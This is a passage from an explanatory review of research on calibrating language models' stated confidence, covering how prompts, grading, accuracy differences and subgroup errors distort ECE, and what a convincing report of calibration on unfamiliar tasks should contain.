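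Word probabilities are no more stable as a baseline. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its probability. They tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. The probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed only the question, well below the stated confidence at 0.70, but 0.76 when the answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text also changed which of the two measures had the lower ECE. Whether calibration training beats the model's own probabilities therefore depends on what text comes before the answer when researchers measure them.

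The grading method also affects measured calibration. When Kim and Kang switched to accepting only exact matches, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average. That alone raises an overconfident model's measured ECE by about 0.11, although the model hasn't changed. Some groups use exact matching and others have a language model judge the answers, so differences in ECE between papers can come from the grading.

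They also had models rate answers that the researchers supplied, with results that raise doubts about what stated confidence measures:

- A correct answer in its standard form got 0.11 more confidence than a correct answer in another accepted form.
- A correct answer got only 0.06 more than a plausible wrong one. In 46% of pairs the two got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more.
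- On questions that a model had got wrong, its own wrong answer got about as much confidence as the correct one.

The test was run mostly on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, and none had calibration training. But it would also suit a model trained with RLCR. If swapping a right answer for a plausible wrong one lowered the model's confidence, the model would have learned to judge the answer and not just the question.

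### Calibration at equal accuracy

Suppose that two models each state 0.9 on average when they are right and 0.8 when they are wrong, so their confidence behaves identically. The first is right 40% of the time. Its average confidence is 0.84, and if it is overconfident at every level, its ECE is 0.44. The second is right 70% of the time, which gives an average confidence of 0.87 and an ECE of only 0.17. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove the general case. If two overconfident models differ only in accuracy, their ECEs differ by

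$$(a_2 - a_1)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of the first and second model, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average confidences in right and wrong answers. In the example, this is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$.

One of their remedies reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Here each right answer of the second model would count $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$ times and each wrong one $0.6/0.3 = 2$ times, which would raise its ECE to 0.44. Another compares the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. A third has both models rate the same pool of answers.

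They applied these controls to eight pairs of open models on five datasets, with three ways of measuring confidence. The model with the lower ECE kept its lead under all three controls in only 28% of the 120 comparisons. For stated confidence, reweighting reversed the ranking by ECE in 53% of comparisons between large and small models, and in 60% of those between models with reasoning switched on and off. Each reversal rate comes from 25 comparisons or fewer.

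However, a reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. Model B from the worked example is perfectly calibrated at 60% accuracy. Reweighting its answers to match a model with 30% accuracy raises its ECE from 0 to about 0.19, because its confidence no longer matches its accuracy on the reweighted answers. Reweighting helps show whether one model distinguishes right from wrong answers differently from another, while the unweighted figures show what a stated 0.9 means on the actual questions. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting both the reweighted and unweighted figures.

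*Thinking Out Loud* illustrates the problem. On AIME, imitation training cut the 32B model's ECE from 0.75 to 0.24 while accuracy rose by 56 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which rose from about 0.85 to 0.90, so the whole fall in ECE came from solving more problems. AUROC also improved, from 0.70 to 0.81. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't change AUROC, which depends only on how confidence is distributed among right answers and among wrong answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, ECE fell even though accuracy dropped by 14 points, so the confidence itself must have changed.

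### Errors that cancel, and corrections that add nothing

A model can also have a low ECE because opposite errors cancel, as they do for Model A on easy and hard questions. In that case the two groups are known in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a way to find such groups when nobody has labelled them. For a question $x$, they estimate

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,c - q \mid x\,],$$

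the average amount by which the outcome exceeds the model's confidence on similar questions. The method learns which questions to treat as similar by looking for groupings in which the errors don't cancel. It then tests the groups on new questions, so a grouping that merely fits noise should fail.

The researchers applied the method to 12 base models on four datasets. It identified one group of questions on which a model was overconfident and another on which it was underconfident. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, calibration error in the worse group was at least 0.06 higher than overall calibration error. In those 18, the worse group contained 41% of the questions on average. Standard corrections that adjust all answers with the same confidence in the same way reduced overall calibration error but often increased it in well-calibrated groups. In several model families,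 calibration varied more between groups as model size increased. The researchers studied base models with right-or-wrong outcomes, so it is unknown whether RLCR reduces or increases this variation.

Correcting the level of confidence can also produce an excellent ECE with little other improvement. Wu and colleagues replaced each stated confidence on SimpleQA with a success rate observed on held-out questions, keeping the answers in the same order when ranked by confidence. Llama 3.3's ECE fell from 68% to 1.5%, and its behavioral alignment score rose from −2.97 to 0.02, the score a base-rate predictor would get. The correction usefully stopped the model from misleading users, but its confidence still gave them almost no help in choosing which answers to trust.

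### Checking claims about unfamiliar tasks

These problems combine when researchers report that calibration carried over to new tasks. Suppose training lowers a model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.50 on every answer. On a test with 30% accuracy, ECE falls from 0.65 to 0.20. On a test with 90% accuracy, it rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The average result therefore depends on how many hard tests the researchers chose.

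The MIT results from HotpotQA training partly fit this pattern. RLCR's average ECE was far below RLVR's on the four harder unfamiliar datasets but about 0.10 above it on the two easier ones, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. If only the two easier datasets had been tested, RLCR would appear to damage calibration, even though its confidence ranked answers well on both.

Accounting for differences in accuracy weakens the claim less. On the six unfamiliar datasets, RLVR and RLCR differed in accuracy by only about two points, far too little to explain a gap of 0.25 in ECE. In the Cohere group's 30B experiment, RLCR was much less accurate than RLVR on GPQA but still had the lower ECE. Differences in accuracy are a much more serious problem for comparisons between released models than for these training experiments.

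A convincing report of calibration on unfamiliar tasks would contain at least the following:

- Accuracy, average confidence and ECE for each dataset separately, with both easy and hard datasets. This would reveal a general fall in confidence that happens to suit the chosen tests.
- AUROC for each dataset, calculated across questions.
- The Brier score next to that of a base-rate predictor, and next to a constant fixed before the test. *CALIBER*'s results show that a method can beat its rivals and still lose to a constant.
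- A comparison at matched accuracy, along with the unadjusted figures.
- Results from several prompts, with the same prompts and grading rule for every model. The untrained baseline should get the prompt that suits it best.
- The number of questions that each model declined, and results on the questions that all the models answered.

Tu and colleagues also include calibration and abstention figures in a proposed minimum standard for research on RLVR. The standard also calls for equal numbers of attempts for each model, a measure of variation between runs, and a check for test questions that leaked into the training data. Researchers can calculate most of this from the answers and confidences they already have, without new training. Testing several prompts requires running the finished models again. Measuring variation between training runs takes the most computation because it requires repeating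 the training.
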